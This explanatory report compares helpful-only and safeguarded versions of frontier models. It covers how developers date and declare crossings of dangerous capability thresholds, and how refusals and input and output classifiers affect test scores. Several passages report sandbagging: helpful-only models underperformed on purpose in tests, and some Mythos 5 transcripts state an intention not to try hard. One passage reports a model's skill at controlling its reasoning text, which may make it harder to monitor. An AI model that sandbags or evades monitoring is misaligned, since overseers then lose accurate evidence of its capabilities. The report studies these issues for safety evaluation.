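# Helpful-Only Models and Safeguarded Systems: Which Version Crosses a Dangerous Capability Threshold, and When

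## What are the two versions, and what does crossing a threshold mean?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released one large language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, states that the two have the same weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the trained model turns an input into a reply, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same knowledge of chemistry and of hacking. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic lifts some of these for Mythos 5. A footnote to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and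 Claude Mythos 5*, gives the safeguards as the reason for the two names.

A claim that a model crossed a dangerous capability threshold has no definite date until the speaker names a version. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had evaluated. It also concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on sale. Both conclusions can be true of one set of weights, because Fable 5 has safeguards. Someone who dates the hazard by what the weights can do will look for a day before the release. If the test is instead what an ordinary customer can get out of Fable 5, there may be no such day unless somebody breaks the safeguards.

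### What a request passes through

A safeguarded system is the model that users interact with, together with everything the developer has put around the weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer, and Fable 5 has counterparts to several of them.

The imaginary developer checks the identity of anyone who opens an account, as banks do, mainly so that a person who loses an account cannot quietly open another. An input classifier, a separate model that detects hazardous text, then screens each request from the account. It rejects hazardous requests before the main model receives them and logs the incident. Anthropic screens cyber requests to Fable 5 in two steps. First, a probe checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers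 the model computes as it processes a text). A trained classifier then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

If nothing has blocked the request, the model composes an answer, which may be a refusal if it has been trained to decline such requests. This tendency to decline lies in the weights, so it would remain even if the developer switched off every filter. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks a hazardous answer. The source of a refusal makes little difference to the user, and *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) counts a non-informative reply as a refusal whether it comes from the weights or from a classifier. The source does matter to anyone who wants to know what the model can do, because a developer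 can turn off a classifier in a moment but has to retrain or otherwise alter the weights to remove trained refusals.

Instead of refusing a blocked request, a developer can pass it to an older, less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's own apps automatically send flagged Fable 5 requests to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and notify the user. When software calls Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, a flagged request fails by default with a stated reason, but the customer can opt in to fallback. The classifiers were broad enough at launch that Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Even so, more than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback.

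Other protections work after the reply has gone out. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, each of which might look harmless alone. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' sketch suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks (ways to get around the safeguards) and retrains both the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours. The 24-hour retraining schedule is a demanding assumption.

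A safeguarded system can change even when its weights do not. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed Fable 5 so that requests about building frontier language models also fall back to an Opus model. Changes can also loosen the safeguards. With the successor pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept blocking risky dual-use exchanges but began allowing the public version to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

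### Helpful-only, safeguarded, and the versions between

A helpful-only version is one that a developer has trained or altered to answer every request, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Much of the literature calls it the pre-mitigation model and calls the safeguarded system the post-mitigation model. The prefix "pre-" misleadingly suggests a copy saved before refusal training began. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, no earlier copy exists, and the developer must make a helpful-only version specially for the tests.

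Anthropic distinguished Mythos 5 from a helpful-only version in its biology tests, though the two are easy to confuse. It used an earlier snapshot (a copy of the weights saved during training) with the harmlessness safeguards removed for red teaming, in which experts play the attacker, and for uplift trials, which measure how much the model adds to what people can do. It used the final Mythos 5 for tests in which refusals were unlikely to lower the score. This implies that the final Mythos 5 still refuses some requests by itself. Anthropic did not compare the two directly, though it expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar.

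Mythos 5 is better described as an unsafeguarded version, which means any version with some or all safeguards off. Some unsafeguarded versions have their classifiers off but keep their refusal training. Others are offered through trusted access, which gives vetted users a version with safeguards relaxed in a single field. Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists while keeping the cyber ones. The launch post calls this biology version "Fable 5 with safeguards removed" in one place and "Mythos 5 with safeguards lifted" in another, so readers can't tell from the product name alone which safeguards are on.

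Vague labels have made test results hard to interpret before. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had reported cybersecurity tests on models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. They also found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying clearly how often these refused. A refusal in a capability test looks like a failure, so scores from such versions may understate what the weights can do, and readers cannot tell by how much.

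### Thresholds, and three meanings of "dangerous"

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or an authority requires stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

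In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with only a basic technical background in the field real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021, so the bar doesn't rise as ordinary tools incorporate newer AI. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, without human guidance, it can find flaws in many well-defended real systems that their makers don't know about and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

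Anthropic defines its thresholds differently from OpenAI, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anthropic's lower biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, resembles OpenAI's High. A model reaches it by significantly helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophe. A model reaches the upper threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judges that it falls short of CB-2, though it says the CB-2 judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. On cyber, it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers, in which large operations still need human input, but added stronger safeguards anyway.

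All these thresholds concern capability, meaning what the model, given suitable tools, can do for someone who has its full cooperation. Capability is separate from willingness, which here means how often a model complies with hazardous requests and implies nothing about inner wishes. Testers can confuse the two if they look only at the finished product. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running an influence campaign, the fully trained model refused, which left open whether it could have done it. Testing the helpful-only version resolved this, since that version remained well below the capability needed to run such an operation autonomously.

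Bowen and colleagues consider four combinations of dangerous capability and refusal. A model that has no dangerous capability and refuses reliably is probably safe even to publish in full. One that has no dangerous capability but refuses poorly may be safe for now, though the developer needs better safeguards before building something stronger. A model that has a dangerous capability but refuses reliably may be fit for use over a controlled interface, but the developer must not release its weights. If a model has a dangerous capability and refuses poorly, the developer should not deploy it at all until it has improved the safeguards. They caution that in every case tests give only a lower bound on risk, because testers may miss some of what a model can do, and attackers may later get past refusals that held up in testing.

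Risk is the expected harm in the world, and it depends on people as well as on the model. Someone has to want to cause the harm, have the money and patience to try, and get past the developer's safeguards. Safeguards lower willingness and risk, but they don't change the capability of the weights. OpenAI's framework lists the capability and the associated risk in separate columns, and it makes release depend on reducing the risk. A model at High therefore stays at High after it is released with safeguards. Clymer and colleagues aim to show that a highly capable model with good safeguards can carry no more risk than a less capable model without them. This is the only sense in which a safeguarded system can stay below a threshold that its own weights have passed.

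### The events that could date a crossing

Eight events are candidates for the date.

| Event | Version it concerns | What the date records |
|---|---|---|
| Training finished | The weights, whatever surrounds them later | The capability exists |
| Capability measured | Helpful-only or otherwise unsafeguarded, if testers have one | Somebody has evidence of the capability |
| Crossing declared | Whichever version the declaration names, if it names one | A developer or authority accepts the evidence in public |
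| Trusted release | A version with relaxed safeguards | Vetted outsiders can use the capability |
| General release | The safeguarded system | The public can use the model, though perhaps not the capability |
| Universal jailbreak confirmed | The safeguarded system | One reusable method gets past the safeguards |
| Equally capable open-weight model | Another model, whose weights anyone can download | No developer can withhold the capability any longer |
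| Documented misuse | Whichever version the attacker used | The capability has done harm |

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went through four of these steps publicly. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported test results strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI acted on this measurement before making a declaration, tightening security and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The declaration came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The same day, Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. General release followed on 3 September with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Other models skip a step. Claude Mythos Preview,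 the first model in Mythos 5's class, went to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, with no general release at that time.

The existence date is the date on which some version of a model, released or not, first has a hazardous capability. The end of training is hard to use as this date in practice, because an unfinished copy may already have the capability. Anthropic, for example, tests several snapshots taken during training and considers the trend across them. Outsiders rarely learn the existence date directly, and a test can show only that the model had the capability by the day of the test.

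Confirming a universal jailbreak requires agreement on what counts as one. Anthropic's launch post defines it as a method that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards, while its system card requires only that the method unblock "most or all" cyber tasks. Clymer and colleagues require a method that is automatic or trivially easy and gives answers that match those from unrestricted access. A method that unblocked most tasks but degraded the answers would meet the system card's definition but not theirs, so the date of crossing the threshold would depend on which definition was used.

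The distinction between versions largely disappears with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can remove refusal training through further training and does not have to run the developer's classifiers. The public-misuse date is the date of the first documented harmful use of the capability by someone outside the developer. That date depends on detection as much as on the attack, since an attacker may keep quiet and a victim may never learn that a model was involved. The eight events do not have to occur in the order of the table. An open-weight model could match a restricted one before anyone breaks the restricted one's safeguards, and misuse could begin before any developer has declared a crossing.

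## How is a helpful-only version made, and does it show all the model can do?

Developers have three main ways to make a version meant to answer every request, and each can leave some refusals in place. In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of documents. The developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which normally includes harmlessness training to teach the model to decline dangerous requests.

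The developer can leave out harmlessness training and save snapshots during the rest of post-training. The resulting model has not been trained to refuse, but it may still do so. Some open-weight models refused harmful requests even though their only post-training was in following instructions on harmless mathematics problems, presumably because their pretraining documents contained examples of people and chatbots refusing. An early snapshot also lacks any skill that later training adds.

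Another way is to fine-tune the finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it stops refusing. This keeps most of what the model knows, but it can leave some refusals in place and disturb other behaviour.

The easiest way to make a helpful-only version is to switch off the external classifiers and leave the model's weights, and so its trained refusals, unchanged. This is enough when the model rarely refuses the test questions, as in some of Anthropic's tests of the final Mythos 5.

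Developers seldom explain which method they used. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic describes its helpful-only variants as having their harmlessness safeguards "trained away", which sounds like fine-tuning. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says only that a helpful-only version exists during training and has no safeguards. It also lets outside evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

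### Does removing refusals cost skill?

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned five of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only and compared each with the original on multiple-choice and open-ended questions about hazardous chemistry. The multiple-choice questions test knowledge without asking for anything openly dangerous. For the open-ended version, the researchers rewrote these questions as direct requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe.

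| Llama model (size in billions of weights) | Multiple-choice accuracy, before → after | Open-ended refusals, before → after | Open-ended accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (1) | 22% → 23% | 74% → 8% | 15% → 5% |
| 3.2 (3) | 28% → 29% | 84% → 3% | 18% → 8% |
| 3.1 (8) | 54% → 52% | 80% → 8% | 18% → 15% |
| 3.1 (70) | 64% → 64% | 46% → 8% | 15% → 15% |
| 3.3 (70) | 66% → 66% | 64% → 21% | 15% → 23% |

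Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, while refusals fell steeply. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals without erasing knowledge, at least for the three larger models. The two smallest models scored close to chance on four-option questions, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose.

The open-ended results are harder to interpret. Accuracy rose for only one model and fell for three, although removing refusals should have raised it if they had been hiding knowledge. The fine-tuning may have damaged the smaller models' ability to write a correct answer unaided. The measurement is also unreliable. A ten-point change is about four answers out of 39, and the automatic grader scored one original model at 18% accuracy although that model had refused 84% of the questions. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more, but those scores show only that the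 model can still recognise a right answer, and someone trying to make a weapon needs much more from it.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) went further with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI was preparing to release. The OpenAI researchers first made an ordinary helpful-only version, which refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. The attacker they had in mind had machine-learning expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

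In biology, the specially trained version did much better than the release model. The release model scored zero on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The specially trained version passed the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding web browsing. An ordinary helpful-only version with a good search tool would therefore have come fairly close to their worst case.

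The original gpt-oss never refused on the cyber tests, so training had no refusals to remove there. Training it on 264 practice hacking challenges changed its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from weak general skills, such as misjudging time limits and abandoning promising approaches. The same training might do more for a newer model that no longer makes those mistakes.

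Wallace and colleagues caution that even this effort may not have brought out everything the model can do. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A determined attacker might also add back hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. One comparison suggests that this would not easily improve the model's performance. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and after the same anti-refusal training the two models performed about equally well on biology.

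### Side effects and holding back

Training a model to comply can change behaviour that has little to do with refusing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning. Some further fine-tuning, including on harmless human-written data, raised the score to as much as three times that level. It is unclear whether other models would react the same way.

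In 2026, researchers found a wider set of side effects in helpful-only versions of Claude and of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. Most of the versions they tested agreed with users who described delusions. Two disavowed their own harmful answers when the user later asked about them, which suggests that the training had changed the answers without giving the models a consistent character. Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful requests outright.

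The researchers then made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models by fine-tuning them only to comply, and many of the same faults appeared. Control runs with the same amount of harmless data produced no serious misalignment, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the misalignment. When the researchers also trained the models on a written description of the character they wanted, most of the faults disappeared, though the models often still agreed with delusions. A developer who takes more care can therefore make a better helpful-only version. A tendency to agree with the user could matter in an uplift trial, because a model that endorses a team's mistaken plan helps the team less than one that spots the error.

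One side effect that bears directly on test scores is sandbagging, which means selectively underperforming on a test, for instance when a high score would bring closer scrutiny. The same researchers gave models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a good result would interfere with a goal they had been assigned. Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than the ordinary version, which often identified the set-up as a test in its written reasoning and rejected it. Most other helpful-only versions sandbagged no more than their ordinary counterparts. But the set-up was contrived, and dangerous-capability tests don't normally give the model a reason to underperform.

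Anthropic looked for sandbagging and refusals in 2,440 transcripts from its tests of Mythos 5. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version on automated biology tasks related to the lower threshold, CB-1. Claude Mythos Preview graded every transcript, and a researcher reviewed the nine that scored above a set level. In six, the helpful-only version's reasoning included the option of refusing but then dropped it. In two more, on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, the reasoning included an intention not to try too hard. The ninth involved a coding shortcut. Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small, because the answers were not clearly worse and several of its most important biology tests used harmless tasks.

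Nine transcripts in 2,440 is about 0.4%, but this low rate is less reassuring than it seems because the check depends heavily on what the model writes down. Anthropic has several other ways to measure whether a model recognises a test, and their results agree only weakly. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning text, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

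### Tools, attempts and effort

Even a version that never refuses can score badly if testers give it poor tools or too little time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what seven developers had disclosed about their elicitation. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing helpful-only versions. Both supplied tools and allowed repeated attempts. Anthropic reported whether any of 30 attempts at a hacking challenge succeeded, and OpenAI whether any of 12 did. Neither reported fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss a month later.

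More attempts can raise a score considerably. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

The amount of help two models get can change which one looks stronger. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 when neither had earlier work to draw on. When both received eight graded reports from earlier attempts and a much longer time limit, Opus 5 fell slightly behind on every measure but one.

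To estimate a ceiling on Opus 5's biology capabilities, Anthropic ran each automated biology test on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score. This keeps one weak version from lowering the estimate, but the highest of several noisy scores may be partly luck. Anthropic ran no expert red teaming or uplift trials on Opus 5 because it judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in biology. The ceiling therefore covers only what automated tests can measure.

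### Why a user may get less than the test shows

A helpful-only score can also overstate what a customer can do, because the customer still faces the safeguards. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests, while with safeguards it performed comparably. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

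Testers also bring expertise that most users lack. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with a specialist in using language models and asked them to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The pairs finished in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. A biologist working without a specialist might have got less from the model. In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model helped users more when they had more expertise and were better at drawing out its capabilities. Less expert users still did significantly better than a group that had only the internet, so expert elicitation explains only part of the benefit.

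Repeated attempts have a similar drawback, since they help only if the user can tell which one succeeded. A hacker can usually tell when an attack has worked, so one success in 30 may be enough, but a novice with 30 different laboratory plans may be unable to tell which is sound.

Sometimes the test is too easy. On a test of running an influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model appeared to have reached the limit of what the test could measure, and because the test's targets were simulated people.

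### What these errors do to an existence date

Any version of the model counts toward the existence date, so what ordinary customers can get doesn't affect it. Leftover refusals, lost skills, weak tools and sandbagging all make the model appear to cross the threshold later than it did.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If test scores rise by *r* points a month from one model to the next, and the tested version scores *g* points below what its weights can do, the crossing appears about *g*/*r* months late. For example, if scores rise by two points a month and the version falls six points short, the delay is about three months.

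Developers test individual models rather than a smooth trend, so slightly underestimating a model's capability can make the recorded existence date a whole release too late. If a model just over the threshold scores just under it, the date recorded is that of its successor. Testers can correct this by retesting the older model with better tools, which moves the existence date earlier, but they may have little reason to do so once a stronger model is on sale.

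An overly easy test, by contrast, makes the crossing date too early. If Anthropic had counted the influence-campaign score as a crossing, Mythos 5.1 would have received a date that a harder test might have taken away. Selecting the highest of several noisy scores can also make the date too early. Both errors seem easier to catch than a weak helpful-only version, because evaluators tend to recheck scores near a threshold but not low ones.

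## Which version was tested when developers declared a crossing?

In early 2025, readers could seldom answer this question from what developers had published. Bowen and colleagues read the safety disclosures of six developers and found that only OpenAI's report on o1 compared a helpful-only version with the safeguarded one in any detail. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards on, even though customers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on data of their choice. Anthropic had reported results for low-refusal versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the finished products. Meta stated that it had detected no "meaningful uplift" from its largest Llama 3.1 model but did not say which version it meant. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave no details of tests on either version. Outside evaluators mostly worked with the safeguarded system, possibly because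 developers gave them access only to that version.

Anthropic and OpenAI now disclose much more, often including which version they used in a particular test. The table covers the main judgements from May 2025 to September 2026. A "finding" means the developer concluded that the model had or lacked the ability, while a "precaution" means it applied the protections without determining whether the model had the ability.

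| Date | Model | Judgement | Version behind the evidence | Finding or precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Released under ASL-3 protections | None named in the announcement | Precaution |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | High in biology | Same version as released, safeguards unclear | "Treated as" High |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below its cyber levels, past one alert line | No helpful-only test reported | Finding |
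| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | No significant added risk "with safeguards" | Scores labelled pre-mitigation | Finding, but no threshold named |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | CB-1 treated as reached | Mainly a helpful-only snapshot | Precaution |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | CB-2 not reached | Helpful-only snapshot and final Mythos 5 | Finding, close to the line |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High in biology | Model with trained refusals, refusals counted as correct | Precaution |
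| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in biology not reached | Ordinary and helpful-only versions | Finding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber reached | Charted results from a trusted-access version | Finding |

### Anthropic's precautions

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a standard for safeguards against misuse and security against theft of a model's weights. Under the policy in force in 2025, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below one. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under the standard, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied its release.

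Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, though it had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. It released Claude Sonnet 4, the companion to Opus 4, under the lower ASL-2 standard. It said it might loosen the protections on Opus 4 if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic therefore applied the protections in May 2025 without having confirmed that Claude had crossed a biological threshold.

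Anthropic (2026) tested Mythos 5 to learn what the weights can do and Fable 5 to learn what a member of the public would experience, and it labelled the results accordingly. In biology, it reserved the helpful-only snapshot for tests that might provoke refusals. These included the automated CB-1 tests but not the CB-2 ones, which use harmless tasks such as predicting which virus shells will assemble.

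The CB-1 results were mixed. The snapshot scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. The lower score was slightly worse than those of two earlier Claude models, apparently because Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. The snapshot scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about laboratory problems, compared with an expert average of 0.22. It did not reach the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern for evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

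Besides these scores, Anthropic had strong results from expert red teaming, and it said it would classify a model this capable as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The burden of proof therefore fell on the claim that Mythos 5 was safe. That is a reasonable way to decide on protections, but it makes "treated as CB-1" a weaker statement than "found to be CB-1".

Once Anthropic has the protections that a threshold calls for, it may analyse the crossing in less detail, because the exact answer is "less load-bearing for our overall assessment of risk". This makes sense for a company deciding what to release, since further tests would change little if it will run the same classifiers and access controls either way. But it makes the crossing harder to date. Anthropic has treated many successive models as CB-1, so its record shows when the protections began but doesn't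 clearly show when it went from being unsure to concluding that a model had crossed the threshold.

CB-2 was a closer call, and Anthropic argued it at length. The strongest evidence for a crossing came from the crop-disease exercise. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist, which suggests the model made up for the missing expertise, though six pairs are a very small sample. The evidence against a crossing came partly from a trial in which five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

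Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it. CB-2 concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists, and Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could do so in a few areas at most. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve the team's chances of making a new weapon. Mythos 5 might well have crossed a threshold defined by that kind of help. Anthropic still strengthened Fable 5's protections with new biology classifiers, even though it had not declared a crossing.

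### OpenAI's High and Critical declarations

OpenAI began treating its models as High in biology in July 2025. In a comparison of eight developers late that year, the Future of Life Institute also listed GPT-5 as High and noted that OpenAI ran its final tests on the version it released. This does not show that the safeguards were on, because the institute made the same note about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's tests of that model also involved helpful-only variants. The note may refer only to the stage of training.

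OpenAI says it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) placed that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, at High as a precaution. By August, OpenAI had also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, at High.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company found the model to be Critical in cyber but treats it as High in biology as a precaution. For the biology label, OpenAI tested a model that still refused some questions, then recalculated the scores as if every refusal had been a correct answer.

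| Biology test | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after this adjustment and would have passed two without it. The adjustment changed the result on the test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. Of the test's 60 questions, 16 were refusals that the adjustment counted as right instead of wrong. Astra answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. If it had done equally well on the 16, it would still have passed the 80% threshold, so the result does not depend on assuming that it would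 have answered all of them correctly. However, the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

Because of the adjustment, a reader who plotted the scores over time could mistake more frequent refusals for growing skill. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training. OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests that Astra passed may now be too easy for models, and it says that laboratory studies could still change the conclusion.

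When testing for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version wherever it had trained the ordinary version to refuse. It reported scores for both versions on three new tests. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two of them and slightly worse on the third, which asks how small changes to a human protein affect its function. On that test, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. Neither version reached any of the three thresholds, so the choice of version did not affect the verdict. OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts.

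SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra separately. OpenAI gave SecureBio a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two safeguarded configurations, with the production classifiers off for the capability tests. SecureBio had much wider access than the outside evaluators in Bowen and colleagues' survey.

The cyber declaration is based on a version that most customers did not receive. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September says that the Astra results in its charts reflect Daybreak Blue access, a form of trusted access for defensive security work, and "not the default production configuration". The declaration is a conditional statement about the weights: Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

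OpenAI's experts also gave Astra two real targets in a laboratory, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. It compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

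One way to meet the Critical definition is to build working attacks on many well-defended systems, so whether this qualifies depends partly on what counts as "many". OpenAI's experts described success on two targets, and the company supported this with benchmark results. Irregular, a security firm that also tested Astra, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different targets and conditions, but they suggest that Astra is a more borderline case than an unqualified declaration implies.

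### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds to give early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous capability threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for one of the two cyber thresholds but had reached neither threshold itself. It had not passed the alert threshold in biology and related fields. Outsiders can therefore date the alert as well as any later crossing. However, the comparison found no report of helpful-only tests from Google DeepMind, and if refusals lowered the model's scores, the alert came later than it should have.

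Meta disclosed less about Llama 4. It said that experts had designed tests of whether the model would help people plan or carry out attacks with such weapons, but it gave no classification and did not describe its methods. The institute found no mention of cyber tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These entries are current as of late 2025, and Google and Meta have released newer models since.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, combines a judgement about one version with scores from another. xAI's view is that "with safeguards" the model poses no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. Its scores for dangerous knowledge and hacking, however, are "pre-mitigation", which xAI defines as before safeguards are implemented. The label is hard to interpret. xAI also says that its results come from the final deployed model unless otherwise stated, and that model has refusal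 training in its weights. The scores could come from a separate helpful-only version or from the final weights with the input filter off. They also cover only the mode in which one copy of Grok works alone, although xAI offers another in which several work together.

xAI does not name a threshold that Grok 4.20 reached or missed. It added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge in response to the biology scores. On cyber, it reasons that Grok does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities and so does not substantially increase risk. That compares Grok with its rivals, and if the rivals are already dangerous, matching them is little comfort. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the policies of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let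 standards weaken across the industry.

### Similar scores, different lines

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI reported similar scores on versions of the same virology troubleshooting test, but their declarations differ much more. Anthropic's helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 56%, OpenAI's Astra scored 56% with refusals counted as wrong, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 54%. The expert average was about 22% in all three cases. Anthropic treats its model as CB-1, OpenAI treats its model as High, and xAI declares nothing. The comparison is rough because the companies may have set up the test differently, and none of them bases its decision on a single test.

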